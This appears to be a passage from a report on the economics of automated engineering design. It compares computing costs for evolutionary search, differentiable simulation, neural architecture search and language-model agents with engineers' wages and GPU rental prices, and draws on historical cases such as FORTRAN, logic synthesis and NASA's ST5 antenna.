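A forecaster who assumed that a usable chip design takes only as much computation as a patented circuit would have predicted the crossover much too early. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, a factor of 48,000 delays the crossover by 39 years. The last row is a rough estimate for brute-force search, and McConaghy and Gielen thought better algorithms might make the problem manageable. But they noted that larger circuits could take 6 to 600 times as long to simulate.

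Another reason they doubted that faster chips would solve the problem was that each new generation of chips needs more detailed simulation. Simulating electrical noise traveling through the silicon itself, which designers increasingly had to do, took 30 minutes on four processors, or 120 times the computation in their one-minute simulation. Falling supply voltages were also making some familiar circuit topologies unusable. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years while the computation a design needs doubles every five, the computing cost of a design halves only every five years, and if both change at the same rate, the cost doesn't fall.

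Trust mattered too, because an unfamiliar circuit is risky even when its simulation looks good. Engineers reuse topologies that have already worked in manufactured chips, since a failed chip can delay the product and require new manufacturing masks costing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Evolutionary search found uses elsewhere, including an antenna for NASA, but it did not displace analog designers. Research on evolved digital circuits fared little better for a time, and reached a critical stage around 2010, according to Vasicek's *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming*. *AnalogSAGE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still describes analog design as heavily reliant on human intuition for choosing topologies and setting component values. When the design software company Synopsys announced an AI tool for analog layout in March 2026,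 *Introducing the World's First AI-Powered Analog Layout Synthesis* (Vishwakarma and Shay, 2026) said this work had depended on individual expertise and manual iteration for decades. Cheap computing had been available for years by then, so the remaining gains had to come from using less computation and producing designs that engineers would accept.

### Getting more from each simulation

Calculating which changes would improve a design can reduce the number of evaluations needed. This calculation uses a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the score would change if each adjustable value changed slightly. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time would take 321 simulations for a design with 320 values. A differentiable simulator works backward from the score through every step of the simulation and obtains all 320 numbers in one pass, typically using a few times as much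 computation as an ordinary simulation.

In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues used this method to design soft walking robots. They began with a rectangular body containing 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. The program could change the position and size of each hole and the position of each muscle, 320 values in all. It simulated the robot, scored its forward speed, calculated the gradient and adjusted all the values at once. After nine rounds, a robot that had barely moved was traveling half its body length per second. This took 10 simulations and less than 30 seconds on a laptop. Earlier methods for designing robots that were later built needed thousands or even millions of evaluations, and sometimes days on a supercomputer. Lipson and Pollack's simpler robots took about 100,000 evaluations, though for a different body and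 simulator.

Over 100 random starting bodies, the final speed averaged 0.45 body lengths per second, so the result did not depend on a lucky start. Random search, also limited to 10 simulations, produced almost no forward movement. The average fell to 0.31 when the program could change only the shape, and to 0.08 when it could change only the muscles. The robots walked on two or three leg-like limbs, although nobody had put legs in the starting design. Matthews and colleagues molded one robot in silicone, and it moved significantly farther than a robot they had built without optimizing it.

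Gradients work only if small changes in a design have small, predictable effects. The holes and muscles in these robots therefore had soft edges, so moving one changed the body gradually. When the researchers let the program adjust individual particles of the body, the body's shape did not change and the robots performed much worse. Adding a motor or replacing a wheel with a leg is an abrupt change, with no gradient. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not extend easily to metal parts and rotary motors, and that it can settle on a good design while missing a better one. They optimized only for speed, not for reliability, safety or energy use.

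*Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) combines the two approaches, using evolution to change a robot's outer shape and gradients to train its control system, with a population of 10,000 robots. It describes automatic robot design as still "in its infancy" after three decades, and found only four earlier cases in which gradient-based optimization could change a robot's physical design. *Physics-Grounded Differentiable Simulation for Soft Growing Robots* (2025) extends differentiable simulation to vine robots and notes that gradients are especially informative for soft, flexible bodies. The large saving of 2023 is therefore weak evidence about cars or industrial machinery, where more design choices involve abrupt changes.

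### Cheaper stand-ins for the simulator

A program can also save computation by running the full simulator on only a sample of designs, fitting a model to the results and using the model to score new candidates. McConaghy and Gielen did this for circuits with the same kind of evolutionary search that had failed to win over topology designers. Their program evolved formulas that predicted six properties of an amplifier with less than 10% error. The formula for one measure of stability was a constant plus two ratios of current to voltage, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. Engineers could also read the formulas, and McConaghy and Gielen considered this use ready for industry.

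Park and colleagues use precomputed tables instead of a learned model. They characterize each type of transistor once per manufacturing process, and a simple solver combines the table entries to calculate how a whole circuit will behave. Across all the final designs in their tests, 95% of the calculated values were within 5% of those from a standard circuit simulator, excluding two quantities close to zero. None of the larger errors changed whether a design passed or failed.

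Stand-ins of either kind have a one-time cost, which a firm has to spread over many designs, as with the trained tools in the previous section. They also work best on designs similar to those used to build them. A search that moves to unfamiliar designs may need the full simulator again, and the final design needs it in any case.

### Neural architecture search

The best-documented fall in the computation needed to search for a design comes from neural networks. Neural architecture search automates the choice of how many layers a network has, what operation each one performs and how they connect. In its simplest form, it evaluates each candidate network by training it and measuring its accuracy, so evaluation takes most of the computation.

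Weight sharing avoids most of this training. The researcher trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, and each candidate uses the large network's weights. Some versions also blend the possible operations at each point and adjust the blend using gradients, which makes the choice between operations continuous. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), weight sharing reduced the computation for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that evaluating a candidate separately took half a GPU-day on a language benchmark and 4 GPU-hours on an image benchmark. With shared weights, it took an average of 0.2 and 0.8 minutes respectively, which is 3,600 and 300 times less.

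Part of this saving may be illusory, because borrowed weights give only a noisy estimate of how well a candidate would perform if trained on its own. The same 2019 paper found that an ordinary search without weight sharing came close to the accuracy of weight-sharing methods with roughly the same total computation. The early searches that took thousands of GPU-days therefore used more computation than the task required, and measuring progress from them exaggerates the contribution of weight sharing.

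Later methods skip training during the search. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) surveys methods that judge a network from quick measurements instead. *LLM-NAS* (2025) feeds 13 such measurements into a learned predictor, whose ranking of the candidates correlates at about 0.90 with their true ranking. That is accurate enough to discard weak candidates without training them, but choosing among the best few may still require training.

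The computation required has risen again in some recent work because researchers now search more open-ended spaces. When a language model writes each candidate as new code, no single large network contains all the candidates, so it is difficult for them to share weights. *Structuring Open-Ended NAS* (2026) reports 24 to 30 GPU-days for a search through 500 new architectures, or a little over one GPU-hour per candidate. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) trained 151 candidates at 21 GPU-hours each, or about 132 GPU-days. Its language model produced 1,080 acceptable programs in each round, but the researchers trained at most 16 of them because training a candidate took much more computation than generating one.

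A GPU-day is also an unreliable unit of cost. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports a cost of $988 for 17 searches with up to 160 evaluations each. Of that, $220 went to the language model and the rest to old GPUs that rented for about 8 cents an hour each, or roughly 23 GPU-days per search. At the worked example's $2 per GPU-hour, the same GPU-days would have cost about $1,100 per search instead of $45, although a newer GPU would also have finished sooner.

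### Starting from sensible candidates

A language model can reduce the number of evaluations because it has learned from much of what engineers have written about similar designs. In the earlier example, each of ten parts had a one-in-ten chance of being right, so one circuit in 10 billion worked. Because the chances multiply, if knowledge of circuits raises each one to one half, about one proposal in 1,000 works.

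Park and colleagues measured the reduction in computation on the harder circuits of a public benchmark, where the task is to choose component sizes for a given topology. A genetic algorithm averaged 166 simulations per circuit and succeeded half the time. AutoSizer, an earlier system in which an AI agent steers a numerical optimizer, averaged 68 simulations and succeeded 92% of the time. CRAFT, using the same language model as AutoSizer, averaged 3 simulations, always succeeded, and took about a quarter as long as AutoSizer. Some of the reduction in simulations comes from the lookup tables, which the agent uses for many calculations that do not count as simulations.

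Success also depended on the model using the tables. On four circuits in a commercial manufacturing process, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 produced a passing design in all 20 runs. With the same tables and instructions, the older Opus 5 passed in 13 runs and the smaller Sonnet 5 in 4. Four conventional optimizers, with up to 1,000 simulated candidates per run, never met all the specifications. But when Park and colleagues started two of those optimizers from a good design with only some of its voltages and currents changed, the optimizers succeeded within 100 candidates in 18 of 32 runs. Much of the difficulty was evidently in finding the right region of the design space, and an engineer's knowledge helps most there.

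Knowledge also narrows the search later on, because an agent can work out why a circuit misses a specification, while a conventional optimizer detects only that it does. In one run on the 53-variable amplifier, the instructions included an explanation of what limits the circuit's ability to reject unwanted signals common to both inputs. The agent ranked the transistors by their effect on the problem, then searched only 5 variables together and fixed the problem in 3.8 minutes. In a run without that explanation, it searched 43 variables and took 8.7 minutes.

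Wrong beliefs can have the opposite effect. Razavi (2026), in *Analog Design Experiments With AI*, put 20 questions about circuits to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 55%. It rejected one useful frequency divider because it predicted a side effect that Razavi considers tolerable, and it dismissed an unfamiliar variant of another as a drawing mistake. A blind search wouldn't rule out either design in advance and might eventually try both. This is a reason to combine language models with evolutionary search, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does.

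Proposals from a language model also cost far more than random mutations. Suppose each proposal costs 10 cents. At 5 cents per core-hour, an average evaluation from the 1999 runs would now cost about 0.00002 cents, so one proposal would cost as much as 470,000 evaluations. An entire average run would cost about $7, as much as 70 proposals. Where simulations are this cheap, blind search can still cost less. Language models save the most where each evaluation takes an hour of simulation or a day of training.

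Industrial analog design requires evaluations that take a lot of computation. McConaghy and Gielen test each candidate under 80 combinations of conditions, with a ten-minute simulation that includes layout for each combination. If a search needed only three candidates, this testing would take 40 hours on one of their machines, instead of 152 years on 1,000 machines. Nobody has shown that three candidates are enough for that job. Park and colleagues checked their commercial-process designs only at typical manufacturing conditions and 25 °C, and a person had already chosen the topology. *AaLLM* (2026) uses AI agents to choose both the topology and the component sizes from a specification, and reports a 40-fold reduction in elapsed time compared with existing approaches.

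## The price of computing against the price of engineers

The computing cost of a design also depends on the price of a unit of computation, and in 2026 three common measures of that price showed different trends. Chip performance per dollar had been improving quickly, the rent for a given chip was rising, and the price of a fixed level of language model performance was falling much faster than hardware alone could explain. These measures lead to very different crossover dates, so a forecaster has to know which one applies to a particular design job.

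### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures performance per dollar by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

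The rate over a longer period is similar. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or 5.2 doublings, in about nine years. In the worked example, where the price of computing has to fall by a factor of 3.33, break-even would come in about 3 years at this pace instead of 4.3.

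Whether a design team gets that benefit depends on its software. Epoch AI uses peak figures from specification sheets and warns that actual performance per dollar can differ substantially between workloads. Many physical simulators need higher-precision arithmetic than language models do, and a new chip can be far better at one level of precision without being much better at the other. Outside customers also can't get some of the best performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports. It lists Google's TPU v6e at 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, but it bases that on what Google pays to have the chips made, and customers who rent them also pay Google's margin.

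### What it costs to rent a GPU

Most design teams would rent chips rather than buy them. An H100's 2025 purchase price of $26,000, spread over four years of continuous use, comes to 74 cents an hour. The rent also has to cover the server, networking, electricity, the building, financing and the owner's profit, and it varies with demand for the chip.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year H100 contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The research firm sells price data and helps customers find GPUs, so it stands to gain from a shortage, but later figures from other sources are also high. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of transaction prices with the median of 36 advertised rates. IntuitionLabs, which compares cloud prices, checked what Amazon's cloud service, AWS, charges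 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance.

| Type of price | Date | Dollars per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | October 2025 | 1.70 |
| One-year contract | March 2026 | 2.35 |
| Transaction index | October 2026 | 2.74 |
| Median advertised rate | October 2026 | 3.53 |
| AWS, prepaid | August 2026 | 5.19 |
| AWS, prepaid | October 2026 | 5.97 |
| AWS, on demand | 2026 | 6.88 |

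The worked example breaks even in 5.5 years at $2.74 an hour and in 8.8 years at the AWS on-demand rate, so the choice of row matters as much as several years of progress. A price series that switches from one type of rental to another can show a large rise or fall even when no price has changed.

Contract prices for renting H100s rose by 38% in five months, although before late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most of the industry had expected rents to drop considerably as the more cost-effective Blackwell chips arrived. AI agents were using far more computing, and people were generating more images and video. Memory prices had also soared, and contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen, so some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new installations. By March, customers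 had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

Owners cut the rent on old chips when customers can get new ones, and in early 2026 customers often couldn't. A better chip therefore doesn't necessarily make an older one cheaper to rent.

### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

When a language model does the work, the relevant price is that of an answer of a given quality. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) compiles current and past prices for running benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. For frontier models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or by half every four to five months. The fall came from better hardware, more efficient algorithms and economic forces such as competition.

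This helps to explain how the price of AI output can fall while the rent for chips rises. Developers usually charge for language models by the token, a small unit of text. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), an account of NVIDIA's November earnings call, quotes Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer and interim chief executive, on both trends. Token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, and rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. A provider whose rent rises by 60% while its token price falls by 60% must produce four times as many tokens per GPU-hour to keep the same margin. Newer chips, better software and smaller models can all help increase that output.

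The computing bill in the worked example is for simulation, which doesn't get cheaper because a language model needs fewer operations per answer. If the whole bill were for tokens, and the design needed a fixed level of AI performance, the example would break even within six to nine months at Thompson's rate.

The fixed-level price also applies only if an existing model is good enough. Thompson notes that much of the progress on benchmarks has required costlier models. A firm whose design job is too hard for last year's models has to pay for this year's, so it doesn't benefit from the falling price of last year's performance.

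### Why cheaper tokens need not mean cheaper tasks

If tokens become 60% cheaper but an agent uses ten times as many, each attempt costs four times as much.

Newer agents use more tokens partly because they reason longer and test their own work, and partly because they take on longer tasks. Doubling the length of a task can quadruple the number of tokens an agent reads, because it typically rereads what it has done so far at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads about 5 million tokens in total over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200. The cost usually rises by less than this, because providers charge less for text that their systems have recently processed and agents can summarize old steps.

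An agent that uses more tokens may still be cheaper if it succeeds more often. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $12.50 per success, while one that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $20 per success.

### What an agent's hour costs

One way to compare agents with engineers is to divide an agent's cost by the time a person would need for the same task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, did this in *An update on our general capability evaluations* (2024). It timed people on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and gave the same tasks to agents. On the tasks they could do, the agents cost about a thirtieth of what the human time would have cost at the median wage of an American with a bachelor's degree. In one case, an agent fixed bugs in a software library for less than $2, while a person took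 more than two hours, so the agent cost less than a dollar per hour of human work replaced.

The figure covers only tasks the agents could do, so it leaves out the money spent on failures. It also comes from models current in 2024, which completed mostly short tasks.

METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines what it costs to reach those horizons. Using METR's data on how each model's horizon grows with the money spent per task, Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. For each model, this cost is lowest at a particular task length. Beyond that length, the horizon grows more slowly than the spending, and eventually hardly at all. Ord concluded that hourly costs at the longest horizons had probably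 been rising over time, and that for some models they were already close to the cost of a human engineer.

The two findings are compatible. An agent can be extremely cheap on tasks well within its ability and expensive near its limit, where METR's record horizons lie. An agent fails half the time at its horizon, so retries double the cost of each success there. Ord's analysis is a good reason to expect that the first agent able to do a week of engineering will be too expensive to be worth using for it. It is weaker evidence about how long this will remain true, because the price of reaching a given horizon can fall quickly once a model has reached it.

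Estimates based on the brain are much less informative. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that building an AI system that does one worker's work would cost about $15,000. They assumed that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and that each dollar of hardware provides 2 × 10^18 operations per year. An H100's peak speed is also about 10^15 operations per second, so by this measure one H100 matches one worker. Renting it for a year at the late-2026 price of $2.74 an hour costs $24,000, which is more than the 2023 estimate for building the system. Neither figure accounts for how many operations an actual agent needs to do an hour of engineering.

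### What an engineer's hour costs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, put the median annual wage in May 2024 at $102,320 for mechanical engineers and $155,020 for computer hardware engineers, the closest category to chip designers. Employers also pay for benefits such as health insurance, pensions and paid leave, which make up about 30% of total compensation in American private industry, so dividing the wage by 0.7 gives a rough total. The table also assumes that office space, equipment, software and management add a quarter, and that an engineer works 1,800 hours a year after holidays and leave.

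| | Mechanical engineer | Computer hardware engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Median wage | $102,000 | $155,000 |
| With benefits | $146,000 | $221,000 |
| With benefits and overheads | $183,000 | $277,000 |
| Full cost per month | $15,200 | $23,100 |
| Full cost per hour worked | $102 | $154 |

The worked example's $15,000 a month is therefore about right for an American mechanical engineer but too low for a chip designer. If the example used the $23,100 a month that a hardware engineer costs, it would break even in 2.8 years instead of 4.3. Senior chip designers at large companies can cost far more than the median, especially when they receive shares. But a firm that saves a month of an engineer's time may keep paying for the desk and the manager, so the saving is often closer to the cost of salary and benefits alone.

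SemiAnalysis reports paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for its heavy use of AI. At that price, an agent could use about 20 million tokens for each hour of a mechanical engineer's work, or 31 million for each hour of a hardware engineer's, before it cost more than the engineer. If people spent 12 minutes reviewing the agent's work for every hour it replaced, these limits would fall by a fifth.

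Pay differs more between regions than between the two occupations. Many chip companies employ engineers in India, where pay is several times lower than in the United States, while renting a GPU costs about the same in both countries. If the engineers in the worked example cost a quarter as much, the computing budget would shrink from $60,000 to $15,000 and break-even would take 9.3 years. A fourfold difference in wages always moves the date by the time computing costs take to halve twice, which is five years in this case, as long as wages for checking the machine's work differ by the same factor. Machine design should therefore become worthwhile in high-wage countries first. For a company that can hire abroad, the relevant comparison is between the machine and the cheapest team able to do the job, including the cost of coordinating work across time zones.

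### When demand holds the price up

Extrapolating the price of computing leaves out the effect of the crossover itself. If machine design becomes cheaper than human design, firms will order much more of it and need more computing to do it. Demand for computing will also rise if agents become cheaper than people at other office work. This extra demand could keep the price of computing above its trend and delay the crossover.

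Esposito and Zhang include this effect in their model by letting the supply of computing rise with its price, *p*. Their supply curve has the form *G·p^η*, where *G* is the scale of the infrastructure and *η* measures how strongly suppliers respond to a higher price. Suppose demand has the similar form *A·p^(−ε)*, where *A* is its overall level and *ε* measures how strongly buyers respond. Setting the two equal gives

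*p = (A/G)^(1/(η + ε))*

The price of computing falls only if infrastructure grows faster than demand. With *η* and *ε* both equal to 1, doubling demand while infrastructure stays fixed raises the price by 41%, and doubling both demand and infrastructure leaves it unchanged.

Designing machines uses a small part of the world's computing, so a crossover in one engineering field would barely affect the price of computing. But design firms compete for chips with everyone else who runs agents, and those customers may be willing to pay a lot. SemiAnalysis puts the return on AI tools at 5 to 10 times their cost and concludes that rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. An average user with a fivefold return would break even if the computing bill grew to five times its current size.

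The answer to this objection is that suppliers will build more computing capacity and engineers will find ways to use less of it. Supply grew very quickly in 2026. NVIDIA reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for its third fiscal quarter, up 110% in a year. If performance per dollar also kept growing at 49% a year, the company sold about three times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) describes the launch of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest platform, as the fastest in the company's history. NVIDIA also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75%.

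Rents rose anyway, so demand must have grown even faster. Kress said cheaper tokens had increased use. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, was by her account handling 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier, and 3.5 times as many as three months earlier. Even if the whole 60% price cut had happened in those three months, spending at those prices would have grown by 40%. Kress's company sells chips, so she has a reason to describe demand as strong. Models also improved over the same period, so price cuts probably don't account for all of the growth. Still, the figures fit the objection well, because greater efficiency made each token cheaper without reducing the total demand for chips.

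Besides chips, computing supply depends on land, power and buildings, which Kress mentioned when asked how NVIDIA allocates scarce products. She said the company considers whether a customer can switch the machines on in the quarter they arrive. NVIDIA's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly for memory over several years. Those purchases should ease the GPU shortage eventually, but they do little to ease it in the next month.

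Computing capacity was already hard to rent at short notice in early 2026. AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, but SemiAnalysis reports that they were also renting on shorter terms to add capacity, and renewing leases on H100s and H200s that would otherwise have returned to the market. On-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for even a small cluster of 64 H100s or H200s, half had nothing left. Some customers renewed H100 contracts through 2028, which suggests that they did not expect cheaper computing to be easy to find soon.

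Higher computing rents affect some kinds of machine design much more than others. Computing makes up 93% of the cost of the evolutionary search in the worked example, so a 38% increase in rent would add $76,000 to its cost, more than the engineers' entire fee. An agent that replaces an hour of engineering for $5 would still be far cheaper than the engineer if its price doubled.

Shortages of this kind have ended before. Rental prices fell after the shortage of 2023 and 2024 and reached their low in October 2025. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of Nvidia chips. If the contract price of $1.70 and the later transaction price of $2.74 are roughly comparable, the increase reversed about 1.7 years of price declines at the example's halving time of 2.5 years. The price should also have fallen during the year in which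 it rose, so a design that depends on rented simulation ended up about 2.7 years behind schedule.

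## Earlier cases of machines taking over design work

Price trends can show when machine design becomes cheaper than human design, but they can't show whether engineers will hand over the work or what they will do next. Koza's circuits were cheap to compute by 1999, but industry ignored them. Compilers, chip design software, a NASA antenna and Google's chip layout program provide further evidence, because in each case someone compared the machine's work with what people did or would have had to do.

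### FORTRAN

In the early 1950s, anyone who wanted a computer to evaluate a formula had to write out the individual machine operations, such as fetching a number from a particular address, multiplying it and storing the result. A compiler does this part of the design work by translating a formula, written much as it would appear in algebra, into machine instructions. IBM distributed its FORTRAN compiler in April 1957, and it translated each statement into about seven instructions on average.

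Cost was one of John Backus's main reasons for proposing the FORTRAN project to his manager at IBM in late 1953. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalled that the programmers at a computer center usually cost at least as much as the computer, and that finding errors took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging therefore made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a center, and cheaper computers would raise that share.

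His group's *Preliminary Report* (1954) divided each dollar spent on an average problem into four roughly equal parts: analysis and programming, the labor of coding and debugging, computer time for debugging, and computer time for running the finished program. So people and machines each cost about 50 cents. If computing had become ten times cheaper and nothing else had changed, the job would still have cost 55 cents, 91% of it for people. The group expected FORTRAN to virtually eliminate coding and debugging, which would cut the cost of solving a problem by more than half.

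Earlier automatic programming systems saved labor but typically slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten. At the prices in the *Preliminary Report*, a fivefold slowdown would raise the cost of running a program from 25 cents to $1.25, more than the whole job cost with hand coding. Experience with such systems had convinced programmers that nobody could automate efficient programming. Backus and his colleagues thought customers might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so they spent most of their effort on making those programs efficient.

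The simple way to find an entry in a table of numbers is to calculate its address from its row and column, which requires a multiplication every time. A good programmer who is working through the table in order just adds a constant to the previous address. The compiler analyzed a program's loops to find where it could do the same. Backus recalled in *Transcript of Presentation* that some of the resulting code was so unlike the original program that the compiler's developers suspected errors until they studied it and found that it was correct.

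The group told customers that the FORTRAN compiler would take about six months. It took two and a half years and 18 person-years of work. About 60 computer centers were equipped to use FORTRAN by 1958, so the work came to less than four person-months per center, and the development cost was easy to recover.

The best early cost figures come from the Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming firm that kept careful records. Backus (1958) reports in *Automatic Programming* that a debugged instruction cost the firm about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with the older method, and that users found the finished programs ran at about the same speed. Programming and debugging had made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so cutting their cost to a quarter would reduce the total by 38% to 56%.

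General Motors measured a smaller saving. George Ryckman, who had supervised computer operations at its research laboratories, said in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that FORTRAN reduced the effort of programming and coding by a factor of 5 to 10. The combined cost of people and computer time for programming, compiling and debugging fell by a factor of only 2.5. Compiling was one reason for the difference. *FORTRAN* (Backus and Heising, 1964) describes a program that took 20 minutes to compile, including 10 minutes on an optimization step that left the program unchanged. General Motors was a customer with no compiler to sell, so its figure is probably more reliable.

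Programmers adopted FORTRAN quickly despite their doubts. After eight months, it accounted for 40% of the work on General Motors' IBM 704 computer. By the fall of 1958, it was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 IBM 704s whose owners could use it. When asked why programmers had accepted it so fast, Backus answered that "mainly it was economics" (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

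Programmers still had plenty of work after the crossover. General Motors had 15 to 20 full-time programmers and more requests than they could handle, so it also taught other employees to write programs. Ryckman estimated that the computer's workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if only the original group had been programming, using the old method. Programs also became larger and more complex, and direct cost comparisons soon became impossible because nobody would have written the new programs by hand. A forecaster in 1957 who dated the crossover correctly could still have been wrong to expect less spending on programming.

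### Logic synthesis and the cost of a chip

A digital chip consists largely of logic gates, small circuits that combine signals. For example, an AND gate turns its output on only when both inputs are on. Engineers once chose and connected the gates themselves. With logic synthesis, a part of electronic design automation (EDA), they instead describe what the chip should calculate between one clock tick and the next.

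The synthesis program first translates this description into logical equations and simplifies them. Suppose a warning light should come on when a door is open and the engine is running, or when the door is open and the engine is off. The engine makes no difference, so the program removes it from the equation, and the light needs no gates. The program then builds the remaining equations from a library of gates that the manufacturer can make, each with a known size, speed and power consumption. Finally, it finds the slowest path a signal can take through the gates. If the signal would arrive after the next tick, the program substitutes faster gates or rearranges the logic. Other programs then decide where the gates go and how the wires run between them.

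ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009), a planning document for the chip industry, contains a model of what this kind of work costs:

hardware design cost = number of gates × (annual cost of an engineer + annual cost of the engineer's tools) / gates designed per engineer per year

In 1990, around the time designers began to work from such descriptions, an engineer completed about 4,000 gates a year. The engineer cost $181,568 a year including overheads and used design software that cost another $99,301, so each gate cost $70. By 2009, an engineer completed about 1.2 million gates a year. A typical chip for a portable consumer device had 31.6 million gates and cost $15.7 million in hardware design, or about 50 cents a gate. ITRS estimated that the same chip would have cost about $1.8 billion without the improvements in design technology made between 1993 and 2007.

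No company would have spent $1.8 billion designing a chip for a portable device, so the industry did not save the difference. Instead, automation allowed companies to design chips that nobody would otherwise have designed. ITRS acknowledged that, without continued improvements, companies would have had to settle for less valuable chips.

Much of the gain also came from designing less. The improvements that ITRS listed, grouped by type, give the following factors, which multiply to the 300-fold rise in productivity between 1990 and 2009.

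| Source of the improvement | Years introduced | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of existing circuit blocks | 1997, 1999, 2007 | 18-fold |
| Better tools and working methods | 1993, 1995, 2001, 2003, 2005 | 8-fold |
| Many identical processor cores on one chip | 2009 | 2-fold |

An engineer who places a finished processor core on a new chip gets credit for all its gates, although somebody designed them years earlier. Only the eightfold gain is comparable to automated design as defined here, and part of that gain came from a change in working practices that let one engineer take a block through every stage. On the other hand, the table starts in 1990, so it omits any earlier savings from the first synthesis programs.

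The underlying data are limited. *DAC 2011*, published by the trade site Design & Reuse (2011), reported complaints that the well-known cost chart used data from one company and covered only one design. A Japanese working group cited by ITRS put productivity on new logic in 1999 at 360,000 gates a year, more than six times the roadmap's own figure. The direction of the trend is clear, but the $1.8 billion figure is a rough illustration.

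The roadmap also shows why a lower cost per gate did not mean lower spending. ITRS projected that between 2009 and 2024 productivity would rise another 26-fold and the annual cost of an engineer and tools would roughly double, so the cost per gate would fall by a factor of about 13. But its example chip would contain about 37 times as many gates, so the chip's projected hardware design cost rose from $15.7 million to $43.5 million. Including software, the projected design cost rose from $45.3 million to $99.2 million.

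These are forecasts for one kind of chip, not a record of industry-wide spending. But the situation in 2009 already fitted the pattern. After a 300-fold rise in productivity, ITRS still called the cost of design the greatest threat to continued progress in chips. India and China also reportedly had shortages of chip designers, which would have been unlikely if automation had reduced the total demand for their work.

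As machines took over the choice of gates, companies spent more on the parts of the job that machines did less well. Verification teams, which check that a chip will do what its specification requires, grew rapidly. Software for the consumer chip had cost more to develop than its hardware since 2007.

### NASA's ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission provided a rare direct comparison between an evolved design and a conventional one for the same job. Its three satellites were each about half a meter across and carried two antennas. NASA had hired a contractor, who used conventional methods to design an antenna with four spiral wires. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used evolutionary search to design an alternative made of bent wire.

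Each candidate in the search was a set of construction instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. A simulator calculated how strongly the finished antenna would transmit in different directions and how well it would match the radio equipment. The program multiplied the penalties for each shortcoming into one score and looked for the design with the lowest score.

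The team's first design was already in flight qualification tests when NASA chose a much lower orbit for the satellites, which meant the antenna also had to work at angles closer to straight up. The first design had four identical arms, and their symmetry left a blind spot directly overhead. The engineers switched to a single arm, changed the scoring and ran the search again. They had a new prototype within a month, and it passed its tests.

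They reported that the evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one. On a mock-up of the satellite, efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each type, and 93% with two evolved antennas.

The remaining human work took 60% as long as the conventional job, so even free computing could have saved only 40%, or $30,000 at the worked example's $15,000 a month. People still had to decide what kind of antenna to search for, write the scoring and build the result. They also ruled out branching wires in the second search because the first design had been hard to build precisely enough.

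Linden and colleagues counted human work but not computing, although they thanked NASA for time on a supercomputer with 10,000 processors. Another of their projects, an antenna for a communications satellite, gives an idea of how much computing such work involves. They ran three rounds of search with at most about 25 million evaluations. If each evaluation took one second, the search would need 6,900 core-hours and cost $70 to $350 at the 1 to 5 cents per core-hour assumed for Koza's runs. Computing would probably not cancel out the saving today, but it could have been a serious expense in the mid-2000s for a team without free access to a supercomputer.

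Setting up the search and producing a first design took about three months on both projects, so experience with ST5 did not make designing the next antenna much faster. The redesign was quicker because the engineers could reuse most of what they had just built. This suggests that automated design saves the most where requirements keep changing, as NASA's often do. Nobody recorded how long the contractor would have needed for the same revision.

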